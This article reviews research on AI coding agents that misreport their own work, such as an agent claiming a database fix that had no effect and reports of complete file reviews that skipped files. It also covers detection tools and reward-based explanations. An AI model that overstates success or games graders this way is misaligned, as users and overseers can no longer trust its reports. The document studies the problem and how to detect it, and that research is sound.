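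Using more tests and rerunning them both reduced the share of remaining problems that the method wrongly cleared. That share was 37% with only the reviewer's example as a test, 11% with three tests, and 2.6% with five. When the program used three tests but stopped checking after the first pass, it wrongly cleared 30% and missed every problem that came back. Rerunning the tests only when something relevant had changed gave the same verdicts as running them on every revision, with 34% fewer test runs. These tests were so fast that the record-keeping took longer than the skipped runs would have, but most real tests are slower.

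The 11% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the extra tests came from the same hidden set that determined the right answer. In a second experiment, one AI agent wrote three tests per comment after seeing only the comment and the original code, and another agent independently wrote the tests that determined the right answer. The method then wrongly cleared 13% of the remaining problems (95% confidence interval 0% to 26%). The second agent's tests gave a different verdict from the original hidden set in 92 of 1,284 cases, mostly because a comment could be read in two ways.

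All the revision histories are synthetic, so these rates don't describe GitHub or any other real platform. Alenezi chose the mix of edits and built every partial fix to pass the reviewer's own example. The experiment can show which kinds of edits each rule gets wrong, but not how often developers or models make those edits.

These mistakes still matter for real statistics, which often count closed comments. Alenezi cites a report from the manufacturer Beko that 73.8% of automated review comments were resolved, but that figure doesn't measure how many problems were fixed. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to AI reviewers, counts replies such as "Fixed" and "Done" as accepting the comment. Such replies are a reasonable measure of acceptance, but they aren't evidence that the fix works.

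### A database fix that did nothing

A developer told a coding agent that a program was failing because some of its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When the developer objected, the agent looked again and found that its code skipped any database command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

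The agent had changed the code in a sensible place, but the changes had no effect. This was apparent only from running the program, so a reviewer who skimmed the changes could easily have approved them.

This example comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They searched SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers chose to make public, for cases where a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that the report was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims by type. A claim could belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

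| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", though the page's add and edit controls still lacked the new dropdown |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A to-do list had grown from six items to 14, when it had ten |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A program prints no completion message in trial mode, when it does |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | A fix was "deployed and healthy", when the health check was for the old version |

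Complete inventions seem to be uncommon. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. In one, the agent said it had added tooltips (short explanations that appear when the user points at something) and listed a chart button among "7 locations updated". It had loaded the tooltip code into the button's file but never attached it to the button.

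More often, the agent did some real work and exaggerated what it achieved. The line between exaggerating work and reporting fixes that were never made is blurred, though, because the largest group of overstated claims (32.4% of the total) includes agents that made only some of the requested changes but reported making all of them.

### How often reports are wrong

The 339 claims don't measure how common false reports are. A claim entered the collection only if a user noticed the problem and objected, and the agent then backed down. The collection also has no accurate reports for comparison. Agents sometimes accept blame for faults that don't exist, so Yang and colleagues checked the claims against the records of the work. They left another 56 claims unclassified because the records were inconclusive.

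To measure frequency, they drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Most reports make several claims, so the share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower, at about one in five judging by the published detection scores.

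"Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the evidence, some of which may be true. Yang and colleagues caution that the 37.24% is for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. Developers who publish their sessions may differ from other users, and taking one report per session gives less weight to sessions with many reports.

Other studies get very different rates because they count different things. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used a simple score to search 23,247 pull requests by agents for descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. The score checks, for example, whether a description that mentions tests comes with a changed test file. It can't detect a fix that doesn't work, and it missed 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample.

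Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked only at tasks that agents had failed. In simulated customer service, an agent might tell a customer it had issued a refund when the database showed none. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review sets of files and checked which files they opened. They counted a report as misleading if the agent had skipped at least one file and either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

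| Study | Out of | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled work reports | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Gong and colleagues | Agents' pull requests | A description that clearly doesn't match the code | 1.7% |
| Advani | Failed customer service tasks | The agent said it had succeeded | 35.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews | A misleading report | 80.4% |

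The last rate applies only to incomplete reviews, but these made up 67.9% of all runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent read a single distinctive line of it. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

None of these studies separates claims made in answer to a critique from other reports. Several of Yang and colleagues' examples, including the database fix, do answer a user's complaint, but the team gives no rate for such cases. The closest figures are Gong and colleagues' for bug fixes. Of the 432 descriptions they classified as partly or wholly mismatching the code, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't there, and the share was 53.5% among those for bug fixes. Some of these descriptions may state what the agent planned to do in work it hadn't finished, since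 the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

It is still unknown how often models falsely report fixes after receiving a critique. To find out, researchers could sample only the reports that follow a user's criticism and check each claimed fix against the revision.

### What a false report costs

Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded time. A few long cases raised these averages. The median case took three messages and under six minutes, while one in ten took more than half an hour. The recorded time leaves out the gaps before each user message, so it misses most of the time people spent reading and testing. But it also includes some time the agent spent finishing work it would have had to do anyway.

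Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the first complaint in each case, the figure was still 30.7%. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably annoyance that the software still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had said about it.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and check each one against the records of the agent's work. It looks for the types of false claim the team had found in the challenged reports. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the researchers simply asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

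FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple question, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful by the team's standard. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. Users actually had to press a "Load more" button, which FaithDetector detected and the simple question did not. The researchers warn that their labels and the detector may share some errors, which would make the score too high.

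Model judges did much worse in Advani's study. Five of them read records of customer service tasks and had to tell false claims of success from real successes. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when given the task's requirements. Confident closing messages made them more likely to judge that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. A simple program that searched for telltale words and phrases scored about 0.83 on new tasks.

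The two studies used different tasks and scores, and Advani's judges are older models, so it isn't clear how much of FaithDetector's success comes from checking one claim at a time. But with the same model and records, the simple question missed many more false claims, which suggests the more detailed instructions help.

### Whether the problem is growing

Yang and colleagues call unfaithful reporting a growing concern, citing *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the *ChartRevise* team). That study used a model to find problems that developers had objected to in 20,574 real coding sessions. Of these problems, 22.58% involved inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work.

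Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of problems that were false reports rose while the overall number of problems per user message fell. This share can rise even if false reports become less frequent. For example, if false reports fell from 20 of 100 problems per 1,000 messages to 15 of 60, their share would rise from 20% to 25%.

Some of the rise may also come from a change in how people use agents. False reports made up 26.7% of the problems in command-line sessions and 20.4% of those in code editors, and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. False reports are becoming a larger share of the problems, perhaps because agents have improved faster in other ways, but the data don't show that agents make false reports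 more often.

The study covers only problems that developers noticed and mentioned. It ends in April 2026, but results from Smyth and colleagues show that newer models still do this. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Mistakes, or rewards for sounding finished

Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. The agent that tried to repair the database had written code that should have created the tables, and there is no sign that it noticed the fault before it reported success. In 16.5% of the claims Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated a real edit or a narrow test as proof of a broader result. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, so the agent said the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the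 user tried it.

This explains the file reviews less well, because the agent's input already included a record of which files it had opened. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, a much larger error than losing track of one or two files in a long list.

Another explanation is that training rewards models for sounding as if they have finished. If a grader can't tell whether a model did the work, a confident claim of success may score higher than an admission that something is missing. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the problem could arise even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports, it never learns the difference between doing the work and saying that it has. The problem would then appear only later, on longer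 or more tedious tasks.

Some evidence supports the first version. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. This doesn't prove the training had no effect, since nobody has tested the same models without it.

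Yang and colleagues describe a more direct case from another study, in which a model learned to predict a software tool's output. It began adding assurances of success, which raised its scores from a model judge without making its predictions more accurate. The model was simulating a tool, not reporting on its own work, but an agent could learn the same habit from a similar judge.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement. The pattern fits the reward-based explanation, because those tasks would be the hardest to grade, but models also make more honest mistakes on them.

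No study has directly tested how much each cause contributes. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, 48% of the causes assigned to inaccurate reports were "cannot determine". Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Of the eight models in Advani's customer service tasks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of failed tasks. It tended to reason that its actions should have worked instead of checking whether they had.

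A false report doesn't show that a model intended to deceive. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining an overclaim as a statement that conflicts with evidence the agent already had, whatever the reason. A user deciding whether to trust a revision needs to check it the same way whether or not the model meant to deceive.

Models trained to avoid false claims might learn to do so by reporting very little. Yang and colleagues propose testing graders on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to see whether the accurate report gets the best score. In the tooltip example, the accurate report would still list the places where the agent had added the tooltip, and would list the chart button as missing one.
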